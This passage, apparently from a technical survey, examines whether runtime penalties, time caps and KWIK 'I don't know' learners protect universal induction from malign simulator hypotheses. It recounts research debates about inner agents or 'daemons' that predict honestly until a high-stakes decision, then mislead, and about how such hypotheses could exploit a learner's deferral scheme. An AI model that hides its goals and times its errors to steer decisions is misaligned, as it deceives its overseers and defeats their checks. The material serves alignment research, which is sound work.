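The fixed slowdown in the second row adds its 10 bits only once, but if the running time grows faster than the record, the term keeps increasing. For n³ it increases slowly. Each bit of log loss allows about 0.69 additional wrong predictions, so 60 bits allow at most about 41 in a million predictions. For 2^n the term increases by one bit per symbol. A predictor that gives both possible symbols a probability of one half has the same log loss, so the guarantee is no better than guessing.

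These figures are upper limits, and the actual loss can be lower if a faster program makes similar predictions. Suppose that the true program takes n³ steps, and that a rival of the same length takes n steps but has an average log loss of 0.001 bits per symbol because it is slightly inaccurate. The true program's time term is larger by 2 log₂ n bits, so the rival leads at first. After about 30,000 symbols, the rival's accumulated log loss matches this difference at about 30 bits, and the true program leads from then on. If the true program takes 2^(n/10) steps instead, its time term grows by 0.1 bits per symbol, and the rival stays ahead forever.

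Actual failures occur at the exponential end of the table. An algorithm can approximate S in exponential time, so exponential time is also enough to compute a sequence in which every symbol differs from the one the approximation predicts. For S_Kt, the known algorithm takes doubly exponential time to produce such a sequence. The guarantee for S_Kt is already useless for sequences that take 2^n steps to compute, and the theorems do not establish how well S_Kt predicts sequences with computation times between these two.

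### The price for our universe

The direct hypothesis from the first section runs the laws of physics and reads off the observer's data. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* gives an idea of its running time. A theorem of quantum mechanics limits how many elementary operations a physical system can perform per second, in proportion to its energy. Lloyd applies this limit to the matter that could have affected us so far, over the universe's age of about 10^10 years, and finds that the universe can have performed about 10^120 operations on about 10^90 bits.

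Lloyd also interprets 10^120 as the least number of operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe directly. If a simulation took that many steps, the time term would be log₂ 10^120, or about 399 bits. In the invented example, this would raise the direct hypothesis from 700 bits to about 1,100. By the conversion above, the extra 399 bits allow at most about 276 more wrong predictions.

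Nearly all of the 399 bits apply from the first observation, because the program must run through the history of the universe before any observer exists. After that the term barely grows. In Lloyd's formula, the number of operations increases with the square of the universe's age, so doubling the age adds 2 bits and another century adds about 0.00000003 bits. A program could skip the early universe by starting from the present state, but describing that state would make the program longer.

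The figure also depends on the choice of machine. Under the universal prior, changing machines adds at most a constant number of bits. The effect is larger here because one universal machine may need polynomially more time than another to run the same computation. If switching machines squares every running time, the 399 bits become nearly 800.

The much greater difficulty is that S and S_Kt count steps on an ordinary computer, while Lloyd's figure is for a quantum one. The straightforward way to simulate N quantum bits on an ordinary computer is to store a number for each of their 2^N possible configurations. For 300 quantum bits this is about 10^90 numbers, which matches Lloyd's estimate of the number of bits in the whole universe. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* states that ordinary computers cannot simulate quantum ones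 efficiently, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

If simulation time grows exponentially with the number of quantum bits, the penalty for predicting a small quantum experiment is still small. Simulating 50 quantum bits takes about 2^50 steps, which adds 50 bits to the penalty only once, even if the experiment runs thousands of times. But an exact simulation of 10^90 quantum bits would take around 2^(10^90) steps and add about 10^90 bits. No observer could collect enough data to overcome a penalty of that size, so the exact laws of quantum physics would never dominate the prediction.

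The practical damage might be limited, because the faster, approximate physics that the prior would favor could still predict most of what a camera records. But its predictions would be unreliable where many particles interfere with one another, as in a large quantum computer. If the prior counted steps on a quantum machine instead, the penalty would again be on the order of Lloyd's 399 bits, provided that a quantum computer can simulate all of physics efficiently. Lloyd expects that it can, but notes that we won't know how much computation it takes to simulate quantum gravity until we have a complete theory of it.

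### Stronger penalties and cutoffs

Dividing by t is a mild penalty, and a designer could choose a stronger one. If a prior gives each program the weight 2^(−|p|)/h(t) for some increasing function h, the derivation above still works, and the time term becomes log₂ h(t). The next table, also calculated by arithmetic, compares several choices of h.

| Weight divided by | n³ steps, n = 1,000,000 | 10^120 steps |
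|---|---|---|
| t | 60 bits | 399 bits |
| t² | 120 bits | 797 bits |
| t^10 | 598 bits | 3,986 bits |
| 2^((log₂ t)²) | about 3,600 bits | about 159,000 bits |
| 2^(√t) | 1,000,000,000 bits | 10^60 bits |

Raising t to a higher power multiplies the time term by a constant. The term still grows only logarithmically for a polynomial-time process, so the guarantee keeps the same form with a larger constant. In the last row, however, a program that takes n³ steps to print n symbols would have a time term of a billion bits when n is a million, which is a thousand times worse than guessing. Even a program that takes n² steps would have a term of n bits.

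Filan and colleagues explain the general limit by comparison with the uniform prior, which gives every string of n bits a probability of 2^(−n). This prior treats all records as coin tosses and never learns, yet it gives each string at least 2^(−n) times its probability under the true process. A discount that grows as fast as 2^n therefore doesn't guarantee any learning, and a useful penalty must reduce the weight of the true process more slowly than that.

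A stronger penalty is attractive as a defense because a smaller difference in running time is enough to cancel the simulator's lead. In the invented example, the difference must be a factor of about a million under 1/t^10, compared with 10^60 under 1/t. But the stronger penalty also favors any false hypothesis that runs faster than the truth. A crude approximation that ran a million times faster than the true physics would start with an advantage of about 200 bits instead of 20, so the observer would need ten times as much evidence to reject it.

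Another option is a cutoff, which excludes slow hypotheses. Filan and colleagues compare S_Kt with a method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. The user of Vovk's method sets limits on the time and information needed to calculate the probabilities, and the method then predicts any process within those limits. It runs in polynomial time, which S_Kt cannot do, but offers no guarantee for a process even slightly over the limits. S_Kt's guarantee covers every polynomial time limit, and the user does not have to choose one in advance.

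Leshem combines predictors from a list in which every predictor always produces an answer, adding new ones on a schedule as the sequence grows. On every sequence, the combination's average loss eventually exceeds that of any predictor on the list by at most an arbitrarily small amount. The main construction uses a very broad class of predictors, which may run for an astronomically long time, but the same method works with predictors that obey a fixed time limit. In that case, the combination's running time depends on the schedule.

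In a list of this kind, a predictor's running time does not reduce its weight. The drawback is that the theorem gives no guarantee for processes that no listed predictor can handle. If the true physics requires more time than the limit allows, the true hypothesis has no weight, and no amount of data can change that. Under S_Kt, it would have a small weight that evidence could still increase, as long as its running time did not grow exponentially with the length of the record.

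## Whether a runtime penalty removes simulators: the debate from 2016

A simulator hypothesis takes more computation than a direct one because its program must run a whole civilization before the inhabitants can start working out what their targets will observe. The direct hypothesis runs a single world and reads off the data. A prior that penalizes running time should therefore favor the direct hypothesis, and the debate is over whether the penalty is large enough to remove simulators.

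### The odds

Suppose both hypotheses have predicted every observation correctly, and the prior divides each program's weight by its running time. The odds then depend on two differences:

log₂(odds for the simulator) = bits saved in length − log₂(t_sim / t_dir),

where t_sim and t_dir are the running times of the simulator and the direct hypothesis. A simulator that takes 2^60 times as long, or about 10^18 times, loses 60 bits. In the invented example it saved 150 bits on the bridge rule and 50 on the laws of physics, so it would still lead by 140. If it saved only 40 bits, which is what a trillion copies of the user's world are worth in Wei Dai's variant, the direct hypothesis would lead by 20.

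The ratio of running times depends on how the inhabitants produce their predictions. If they repeat the direct hypothesis's computation inside their own world, the ratio is their world's total computation, including the ages before life appeared, divided by the amount they use to repeat it. If they use one part in 10^18 of the total, the penalty is 60 bits, but if they use one part in a thousand, it is only 10.

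The inhabitants may also predict our observations with approximate physics. Exact physics would take about 10^120 steps on Lloyd's figure, a penalty of 399 bits. If the inhabitants' world takes less computation to run than ours, their whole program might take 10^100 steps, a penalty of 332 bits, and the runtime penalty would then favor the simulator. A defender can answer that a direct program could use the same approximations without also running a civilization. But that program has to contain the approximations in its text, whereas the inhabitants work them out as their world runs. Christiano and the researcher Michael Cohen later debated this trade-off at length.

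### Reasoning about simulators without running them

By mid-2017 the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor had raised a different objection, in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. She imagines a human who sits in a sealed room and thinks for a year before typing an answer. People outside ask an inductive predictor to predict the answer so they can use it a year early. Distant aliens who want to influence these people could guess the data the predictor has seen and arrange for copies of the situation to end with a message they chose. Instead of simulating the copies, the aliens could build "zoos," real planets that resemble Earth, and use tiny machines to change what the human types.

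Taylor doubts that a runtime penalty would help against a zoo hypothesis, even though the large universe it includes around the planet seems slow to simulate. She argues that a program does not have to run that universe, because it can contain the local physics and a procedure for estimating the probability that the planet is in a zoo. For the procedure, she suggests something like a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. The whole program could be both short and fast.

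A commenter asked how the program could determine what the aliens would write without simulating them, and why a controlled Earth should ever have more prior weight than an uncontrolled one. Kosoy's later work suggests a partial answer to the first question. She holds that a powerful reasoner could not predict any one simulated civilization in detail but could estimate what such civilizations tend to want. She calls this study of possible worlds and their inhabitants "metacosmology."

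Her answer is more convincing for some attacks than for others. If the decision depends on a yes or no, the program needs to estimate only which answer the aliens would prefer. A long manipulative message might take the aliens years of research to compose, and a program that skips the research may be unable to produce it. The many zoos could also have more prior weight together than the one uncontrolled planet, as in Wei Dai's variant.

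Taylor's example can also be used to estimate how much a runtime penalty would matter. A direct model of the human in the room must reproduce a year of thought. If another year of thought, requiring the same amount of computation, is enough to reason about the aliens, the running time doubles. The penalty is then 1 bit if the prior divides by t and 10 bits if it divides by t^10, and neither comes close to canceling a lead of 200 bits. If reasoning about aliens takes a trillion times as much computation as reproducing the human, the penalties are 40 bits and 400 bits, and the stronger one would cancel the lead. The objection therefore depends on how much computation metacosmology takes compared with the task at hand, which nobody knows.

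### Penalties that would certainly work

One commenter proposed dividing each program's weight by 2^t, so that each step of computation lowers the weight as much as an extra bit of program length. This penalty would rule out programs that simulate civilizations, but also those that do an extra year of abstract reasoning.

A penalty of 2^t also removes almost every other hypothesis, so a predictor can learn only patterns that take almost no computation. Suppose a program can copy one symbol of the record out of its own text in one step. Each symbol then adds one bit of length and one step, for a penalty of 2 bits. A law of nature that needs three steps per symbol is penalized 3 bits per symbol, so it falls behind the copying program by another bit with every observation. There is a copying program for every possible continuation, so together they act like the uniform prior and never learn.

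Taylor reports a related idea of Christiano's about neural networks. Many networks use the same parameters in many places, which is called weight sharing. Without it, every operation needs its own parameters, so more computation always means a longer description. Christiano thought that networks without weight sharing are probably benign. A civilization has a short description only because a few short laws apply everywhere in its world at every moment, and a network without weight sharing would have to store those laws again for each place and moment. Taylor notes that large convolutional networks, which share weights and can run the Game of Life, face the same problem as universal induction. She hoped that studying universal induction, the harsher case, might show how to protect networks that share weights, but she had no argument that it would.

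### What the attack requires

Kosoy concludes that the attack can affect speed priors and neural networks as well as the universal prior, because it needs only a preference for simplicity, a bridge rule and enough reasoning power.

She makes the point with a story in which wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being soon masters the local laws of nature, but it cannot explain why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid or a patch of seawater. Metacosmology offers an explanation, because many simple universes contain civilizations that would want to simulate exactly this being's point of view. The simulation hypothesis explains nothing about the laws of the world, but it gives a very simple explanation of the observer's place in it. The being therefore comes to believe that it is in a simulation and starts serving the simulators.

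A runtime penalty doesn't remove the cause of this belief, because it doesn't shorten the direct hypothesis's bridge rule. It acts only on the reasoning, by penalizing the computation that metacosmology requires. If a hypothesis's prior weight is divided by its runtime t, a million times more computation adds a penalty of only about 20 bits. Dividing by 2^t rules out metacosmology, but also most other reasoning. Kosoy warns against relying on a predictor's inability to do metacosmology, because such a defense fails once the system becomes more capable.

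A commenter replied that no metacosmological argument could make him more than 95% confident, because the whole line of reasoning is so uncertain. He would prefer a system that avoids such thoughts or stops to ask for guidance when it has them. Kosoy answered that his doubt comes from not knowing any metacosmology, and that the theory would deserve more confidence if it explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain. No such theory exists yet, and her conclusion that advanced reasoners would find one persuasive is a conjecture.

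### Better priors inside the prior

In 2020 Christiano made a more general argument, which applies to any prior that an agent could improve by thinking. Solomonoff's prior is only one of many with the dominance property, and some of the others are bad. For example, in a programming language where every character has to appear ten times in a row, a program that takes 1,000 characters in an ordinary language takes 10,000. But a 100-character interpreter for the ordinary language takes only 1,000 characters, and the original program can follow it without the repetition, for a total of 2,000. Under a prior based on the bad language, most explanations would therefore go through the interpreter.

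An intelligent agent can serve as the interpreter. Before it sees any data, it can infer from its own existence that the world must be one in which it could exist, and it can ignore worlds in which its choices don't matter. This rules out most programs and leaves more probability for the remaining ones. If specifying the agent takes fewer bits than its better prior saves, the agent's program will outweigh the direct hypothesis. Christiano worries that the agent, like the simulators, might stop predicting honestly once nobody can check its predictions.

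A stronger penalty gives the agent less time to think. Suppose, for illustration, that specifying the agent takes 300 bits and its prior saves 400, so that it breaks even at a penalty of 100 bits. If the outer prior divides a program's weight by its running time t, the agent's program can run 2^100 times as long as the direct hypothesis and still break even. With t^10 it can run about a thousand times as long, and with 2^t it can use only 100 extra steps. But a stronger penalty may also make the outer prior worse by our own standards, since it favors fast but false theories, and this gives the agent more to improve.

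Christiano proposes giving the system a prior so good that agents inside it have nothing to gain by substituting another. He calls this a competitive prior and judges competitiveness by the beliefs we would endorse on reflection. A runtime penalty could be part of such a prior, but only if it reflects what we believe about the world. A penalty chosen because it puts simulators at a disadvantage would be another defect for agents to exploit.

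Christiano estimates neither the length of the agent nor the size of the saving, so his argument does not show that the agent's program wins in any particular case. He also doubts that it is important in practice. In a later exchange with Kosoy, he argued that if a predictor finds and runs a mind much smarter than the predictor's user, the user is wasting computing power that could have made the predictor smarter. Kosoy objected that the predictor can infer what an attacker would do without running it. Christiano agreed that this would be less wasteful, but still thought it was a poor way to learn about the world.

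### A hard cap on length and running time

A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* proposed a cap as a simpler alternative to a graded penalty. The proposal fixes a length N and a time limit T, gives every program of exactly N bits the same weight, and stops any that runs longer than T steps.

This prior still favors simple hypotheses. With N = 1,000, a program that needs only 700 bits can fill the other 300 with bits that have no effect. There are 2^300 ways to do so, out of 2^1000 programs, so the hypothesis has a weight of at least 2^(−700), as it would in the universal prior. Running time does not affect the weight of a program that finishes within the limit.

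Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proves an error bound for capped induction with an added limit on memory. Let P* be any program that fits within all the limits, and let K(P*) be its shortest length on the machine in use. The expected total log loss of the capped predictor exceeds that of P* by at most K(P*) bits, for data in any order and from any source. If P* describes the true process exactly, this is the familiar guarantee of universal induction. If P* is an approximation, the predictor does about as well as the approximation. Changing the machine adds the length of a translating program to the bound and requires somewhat more time and memory.

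The caps on length, running time and memory are useful only if some program within them predicts well enough. Bushnaq concedes that some problems may have no such program. He observes that people often predict the real world well with limited computation, and says he does not know why.

Another commenter objected that a time limit will usually exclude our own universe. The proposer accepted this but replied that most sciences already work with approximations. The critic then asked what would keep the winning program from having goals of its own. The program might be a better prediction algorithm that the search happened to find, with its own prior and its own reasons for predicting well. The proposer doubted that a general predictor running some program could be the shortest way to write that program. The critic answered that a moderately complex world can easily take more bits to describe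 than a good predictor.

The proposer and the critic did not settle whether the error bound would rule out such a program. The proposer pointed out that the bound covers all the errors the predictor will ever make. The critic answered that a program with goals can stay well within that total and choose when to make its errors. An example with four hypotheses that fit the record equally well supports the critic. The figures are invented, and each total is the length plus the penalty, in bits.

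| Hypothesis | Length | Steps | Total, dividing by t | Total, dividing by t^10 | Within a cap of 2^80 steps | Within a cap of 2^120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact physics | 700 | 2^400 | 1,100 | 4,700 | no | no |
| Approximate physics | 850 | 2^60 | 910 | 1,450 | yes | yes |
| Simulated civilization | 500 | 2^460 | 960 | 5,100 | no | no |
| Abstract reasoning about simulators | 600 | 2^100 | 700 | 1,600 | no | yes |

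With no penalty, the simulated civilization has the lowest total and dominates the predictions. Dividing by t removes it but leaves abstract reasoning 210 bits ahead of approximate physics. Dividing by t^10 puts approximate physics ahead by 150 bits. A cap of 2^80 steps excludes everything except approximate physics. Raising the cap to 2^120 steps allows abstract reasoning, with its full lead of 250 bits.

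Under that looser cap, a false prediction by the abstract reasoner would not violate Bushnaq's bound, just as the simulators' false prediction did not violate dominance. The 600 bits lost in finding the reasoner and the 250 bits lost in the error add up to the 850 bits that the bound allows when P* is approximate physics.

The cap therefore has to fall between the running time of a good direct predictor and that of the fastest malign program. In the table, these differ by a factor of 2^40, which leaves plenty of room for the cap. In Taylor's sealed room, if one more year of thought is enough to reason about the aliens, they differ by only a factor of two, and a designer who knows neither running time could hardly set the cap between them. Even with a well-chosen cap, running all 2^N programs is infeasible for any N large enough to be interesting. The proposer added that the guarantee fails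 on real hardware, where a program could do more than print predictions and might try to interfere with the machine running it.

### Efficient induction and neural networks

Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, look for a version of universal induction that is practical to run. They consider data from an unknown randomized program that is s bits long and runs for at most t steps. They prove that a single algorithm can learn to predict any such source in time polynomial in t, using a number of observations that grows in proportion to s. The proof assumes that a fast algorithm can approximate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. This assumption is unproven, but it would hold if typical instances of problems in NP, those whose solutions are easy to check, were also easy to solve.

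They guarantee that the prediction at a randomly chosen position in the sequence is accurate with high probability. If the chance of failure is 1%, a sequence of a million symbols can contain 10,000 positions with poor predictions. This standard is sensible when errors fall at random, but it offers no protection against simulators, which would concentrate their errors on the few positions where a decision depends on the answer.

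Bushnaq extends the capped bound to neural networks whose parameters start from a uniform distribution. The new bound replaces program length with the logarithm of a ratio, the volume of the whole parameter space divided by the volume of the region that gives nearly the same predictions as a good predictor. It holds for data unlike the training data, but it also limits total loss, so it has the same gap. It is an open question whether such a network's prior resembles a prior over capped programs. Bushnaq guesses that capped programs can match any network, given enough time, but doubts that every kind of network can match the programs. If some kinds cannot, the malign-prior argument may be weaker for them or take a different form.

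### How much of the lead has to go

In a comment on Taylor's post, Kosoy divided the problem in two. A designer must first bring the true hypothesis's probability close to that of the malign ones, then make the learner act safely while it remains uncertain which is right. For the first task, she suggested letting the agent refer to its own source code with little added complexity. The bridge rule could then be "find the place where this code is running," which is much shorter than a full description of the observer's location.

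Christiano has estimated that methods for responding to uncertainty stop working once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the probability, so the true hypothesis must be within about 30 bits of them. A runtime penalty would then have to remove 170 bits of the simulator's 200-bit lead. If the prior divides by t, the simulator must still be 2^170, or about 10^51, times slower than the direct hypothesis. If it divides by t^10, a factor of about 130,000 is enough. Taylor remarked that the second task, acting safely under the remaining uncertainty, sounded a lot like KWIK learning, in which a learner may decline to answer.

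## Learners that say "I don't know": KWIK learning from 2008

A KWIK ("knows what it knows") learner must either predict accurately or admit that it can't, in which case it sees the right answer. In universal induction, such a learner would predict only when all the hypotheses that fit the record agree, whatever their weights. In the earlier example, the direct hypothesis could then block the simulators' false symbol even though the simulators outweighed it by a factor of 2^200. But any other surviving hypothesis could block a correct prediction in the same way.

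### The definition

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, developed the framework for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and its actions determine what data it sees. In their example, an agent repeatedly crosses a small road network with unknown costs. It tries the shortest route, which costs 13, and fits a plausible set of costs to what it observed. These put both other routes at 14, so it keeps to the first route and never discovers that one of the others costs 12. An agent that worked out which costs its data determine would notice that the cheaper route's cost was still unknown and try it.

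The formal setting has a set of possible inputs and a class H of hypotheses, each of which assigns an output to every input. One of them, h*, is correct, so the framework assumes realizability. The learner also receives an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. Each step then goes as follows:

1. An input x arrives. An adversary may have picked it.
2. The learner outputs either a prediction or the symbol ⊥, which means "I don't know".
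3. A prediction must be within ε of h*(x). A single prediction outside that range makes the whole run a failure.
4. After ⊥, the learner observes the correct output, possibly with random noise.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ, and the number of deferrals (steps on which the learner outputs ⊥) must stay below a fixed limit. Ideally the limit is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that define H. Without a limit, a learner could satisfy the accuracy requirement by deferring forever.

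KWIK combines parts of two older frameworks. In "probably approximately correct" learning, the learner trains on labeled examples and must then be accurate on new ones from the same distribution. In mistake-bound learning, an adversary may choose the inputs, and the learner may make a limited number of errors. KWIK also lets an adversary choose the inputs, but it allows no errors except with probability δ.

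### The enumeration algorithm

If H is finite and the data have no noise, a simple algorithm works. The learner keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit everything it has observed, and computes what each predicts for the new input. If they all agree, it outputs that prediction. If any two differ, it defers, observes the answer, and deletes every hypothesis that was wrong.

This learner never makes a mistake. The correct hypothesis h* is never wrong, so it always stays on the list, and any unanimous prediction is also h*'s prediction.

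It also defers at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. It defers only when hypotheses on the list make different predictions. At most one of those predictions is right, so the learner deletes at least one hypothesis after seeing the answer. The list starts with |H| hypotheses and the learner never deletes h*, so there can be at most |H| − 1 deletions.

Li and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a bar. One patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second patron is there to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who these two patrons are. With ten patrons there are 10 × 9 = 90 hypotheses, so the owner has to defer at most 89 times. Memorizing the outcome for each possible group of patrons could take up to 1,024 deferrals.

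### Noisy data

When the data are noisy, one observation no longer refutes a hypothesis. The simplest case is a biased coin whose probability of heads the learner must estimate. It never observes the probability itself, only heads or tails, so it defers for T tosses and then predicts the fraction that came up heads. A standard inequality due to Hoeffding shows that this estimate is within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

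T ≥ (1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ).

For an accuracy of 0.05 and a 1% chance of failure, this is 1,060 tosses. Halving ε multiplies the number by four, to about 4,240. Reducing δ adds far fewer tosses. With ε still at 0.05, a 0.01% chance of failure takes only about 1,980.

A similar calculation covers two hypotheses that predict different probabilities. If the predictions are within ε of each other, the learner outputs the midpoint. If they are further apart, it defers, then adds the squared difference between each hypothesis's prediction and the outcome to that hypothesis's running total. After about (8/ε²) · ln(3/δ) deferrals, the learner can discard the hypothesis with the larger total. With the same ε and δ, discarding one wrong hypothesis takes about 18,000 deferrals, although fewer are enough if the hypothesis is further off.

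### Ten mistakes or 1,023 deferrals

A learner that must always answer can follow the majority of the hypotheses that fit so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so a learner starting with 1,024 hypotheses makes at most 10 mistakes. The enumeration algorithm makes no mistakes, but it may say "I don't know" up to 1,023 times.

The larger number comes from the requirement never to be wrong, not just from the algorithm. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, study learners that are allowed both to defer and to make mistakes. One of their examples amounts to finding the single combination that opens a lock. With 1,024 combinations, a learner that always predicts "this one won't open it" is wrong once. A learner that must never be wrong has to defer on each new combination until it finds the right one or only one is left.

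Sayedi and colleagues show that allowing even one mistake greatly reduces the number of deferrals. With 1,024 hypotheses again, the learner follows the majority if fewer than 32 hypotheses dissent, and otherwise defers. Each deferral deletes at least 32 hypotheses, so there are at most 32 deferrals before the first mistake. A mistake means that the dissenters were right, which leaves fewer than 32 hypotheses for the enumeration algorithm. The total is at most about 64 deferrals, and adjusting the threshold along the way reduces it to about 45. Their general formula for k mistakes is (k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1)) deferrals.

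| Mistakes allowed | Deferrals, with 1,024 hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | about 45 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 |

For most uses, it is worth making one mistake to avoid nearly a thousand questions, but not if a single mistake can be catastrophic. Jessica Taylor made this argument on a wiki page, *Reliable prediction* (2016), where she wrote that most standard learning guarantees are too weak for high-stakes settings in which new data may not resemble the training data. If each deferral takes an hour of somebody's time, 1,023 of them take about half a year of work. The harm from a mistake has no such limit, and the bound on the number of mistakes does not restrict when they happen.

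Dominance has the same gap. With 1,024 hypotheses of equal prior weight, it allows 10 bits of extra log loss, one for each mistake majority voting can make. Under KWIK, a malign hypothesis gains nothing by waiting to err until the decision that matters, because h* then disagrees with it and the learner defers.

### Programs as hypotheses

Now let H contain all programs of exactly k bits, each run with a time limit so that the learner never waits forever for an answer. There are 2^k such programs, so the enumeration algorithm defers at most 2^k − 1 times. This bound is about a million for 20-bit programs. The direct hypothesis in the earlier example was 700 bits long, and for programs of that length the bound is about 5 × 10^210, while majority voting would make at most 700 mistakes.

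The number of deferrals could be far smaller. If the surviving programs split evenly on every contested question, each answer would eliminate half of them, and 700 deferrals would be enough. The worst case arises only when a single program's prediction differs from the rest on each contested question. There is no reason to expect this pattern from ordinary wrong programs, but the inhabitants of a malign program choose when its predictions differ.

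Without noise, a single malign program can force only one deferral, because the answer then refutes it, but the inhabitants of its simulated world can choose when. Forcing many deferrals takes many programs, and these may be plentiful. Suppose a simulator needs 30 bits fewer than k, and its inhabitants can read the spare 30 bits as a serial number. The class then contains about a billion versions of their world, and the inhabitants of each could dissent on a different occasion, causing about a billion deferrals. With noisy data, even one program can force thousands of deferrals, by the calculation above.

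This attack gains the simulators less than the original one, because nobody acts on their false prediction. But a learner that defers a billion times is useless, and its users would be tempted to switch the deferrals off. The learner could instead let only sufficiently probable hypotheses trigger a deferral, as Bayesian consensus imitation did in 2021, but this requires the true hypothesis to be among them.

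The designer also has to choose k, and each bit added as insurance against leaving out the true process doubles the limit on deferrals.

Restricting the class to simple rules doesn't always help. For rules of the form "yes if all of these conditions hold", with n possible conditions, Li and colleagues note that a learner allowed to make mistakes can learn the rule with at most n + 1 of them, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) deferrals. With 40 conditions, that is 41 mistakes versus roughly a million deferrals. *Reliable prediction* acknowledges that KWIK guarantees are hard to prove beyond small finite sets and linear predictors.

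### When no hypothesis is exactly right

The bar example shows how learning can fail without realizability. Suppose that two patrons start fights, but every hypothesis allows for only one. The owner sees a fight when the first is present without the second, and deletes every hypothesis in which somebody else starts fights. When the second comes in without the first, all the remaining hypotheses predict a quiet evening, so the learner wrongly predicts one instead of saying "I don't know".

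Li and colleagues left the unrealizable case as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relaxed the definition so that even the best available hypothesis may have some error. They found that an efficient learner under this definition still yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, as in the original framework, but that learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of linear hypotheses, where the number of answers a human must supply may be exponential in the number of variables. In the standard framework without noise, learning a linear function of d variables takes only d answers.

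Tolerating error also gives malign hypotheses more room to mislead the learner. If the best hypothesis is sometimes off by 0.1, the learner must tolerate errors of that size in every hypothesis to avoid deleting the best one. A simulator could then shade its predictions by up to 0.1 on any question and never be refuted. Whether that is dangerous depends on the decision. A bias of 0.1 is harmless when predicting the chance of rain but not when predicting the chance of a reactor failure. The theorems on asking for help that began to appear in 2022 are attempts to work with weaker assumptions.

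### KWIK and malign induction, 2016–2017

By March 2016, Christiano had posed a problem that led Taylor to KWIK. His forum post *Active learning for opaque predictors* describes a predictor that assigns 50% probability to the intended model and 50% to an adversarial simulation. The two disagree only in a few situations that the simulators have chosen. Once a human supplies the true answer in one of these, the predictor can rule out the simulation. The difficulty is finding such a situation before the system has made many bad decisions.

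A longer version, *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, considers a system that answers 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a human would say. The human has time to answer only one of them. A day goes badly if any prediction is unacceptable. Over any sequence of questions, the predictor's total log loss is at most 10 bits higher than that of a good enough predictor.

If the human answers a random question each day, there could be a million bad days. Each bad day involves at least one bit of excess loss, but a random question catches on average only 1/100,000 of it, and the predictor's total allowance is 10 bits. Christiano thinks no strategy can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 (2^10) bad days. In his worst case, there are many equally probable models, each of which makes exactly one odd prediction, much like the combination lock.

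A predictor can achieve the 1,000-day figure if it keeps an explicit list of hypotheses and at least one in a thousand of them is about as good as the good enough predictor. Each day, the human answers the question on which the hypotheses disagree most. Christiano did not know how to do this with a predictor whose hypotheses are hidden, such as a system that outputs only probabilities. Many hypotheses can produce the same 50% forecast, so the forecast alone does not show whether a better predictor would have been more certain.

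Looking for contested questions also creates a risk. In *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, Taylor pointed out that an "evil" predictor could deliberately disagree about a strange question to make the system ask the human, with bad results. She proposed taking questions only in the order they arise. When the predictors that have scored well so far disagree significantly on a question, the system asks the human, outputs the human's answer and scores every predictor on it. When they agree, the system outputs their prediction. A single bad predictor can still wait for a particular question to come up, but it can't make the system ask one it invented. Taylor hoped to prove that the number of questions put to the human would grow not much faster than the number of predictors.

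The predictors may also disagree when the system can't safely pause. Taylor's partial answer was to search ahead for likely questions on which the predictors disagree and settle them early. The search has to be weak and must not look inside the predictors, or it could turn up the kind of question that a bad predictor wants the human to see.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues discussed KWIK in their agenda paper as part of a wider problem, how a system can recognize that its training data leave a question open. They retold a parable about a neural network that learned to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones by the weather, because all the Soviet tanks in its pictures were in sunshine. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tanks and another about brightness would defer when it first saw an American tank on a sunny day. They thought the method needed significant work before it could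 be used in highly capable systems, because it requires one of the learner's hypotheses to be correct and has efficient algorithms only for simple hypothesis classes.

In the exchange below *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Kosoy applied the idea to goals instead of predictions. She considered a learner that infers what a human teacher wants by watching the teacher act. Attackers would design their hypotheses to diverge from the truth only at late times, so that long passive observation would not expose them. She suggested that the learner heavily discount the times at which its hypotheses disagree, and pursue only what the teacher seems to want in the period when they agree. It would then learn the teacher's instrumental goals, such as acquiring useful resources, but not the final ones. Taylor thought this was a decent approach if instrumental goals were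 enough and some further procedure built on them. Kosoy asked which of the open problems listed by Li and colleagues had since been solved, and Taylor didn't know.

Taylor's *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (June 2017) explains why she had stopped working on the agenda paper's problems. She wrote that her line of thought on ambiguous training data "seems like a dead end", though she was not highly confident of that. She had also come to think that making induction benign is philosophically as well as mathematically hard. She found it difficult even to imagine the premises or conclusion of a satisfying proof.

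## Whether the smallest circuit can be deceptive, 2018–2019

If a prior divides a program's weight by its running time, a slow program can still outweigh faster ones if it is short enough. In May 2018 Christiano considered counting only computation and ignoring length. In *Open question*, a forum post he called very informal, he asked whether the smallest circuit that solves some problem, such as predicting his own behavior to a given accuracy, could be a "daemon". By this he meant a goal-directed predictor that answers well because it has worked out that only good predictors survive, and that may answer falsely when conditions change. Later writers call this a deceptive model.

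Christiano saw daemons as a real problem for universal induction but suspected that they disappear when efficiency is the only criterion. He didn't think the question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learners strongly favor simplicity, but he expected that answering it would produce ideas useful for harder problems.

### Gates, depth and program length

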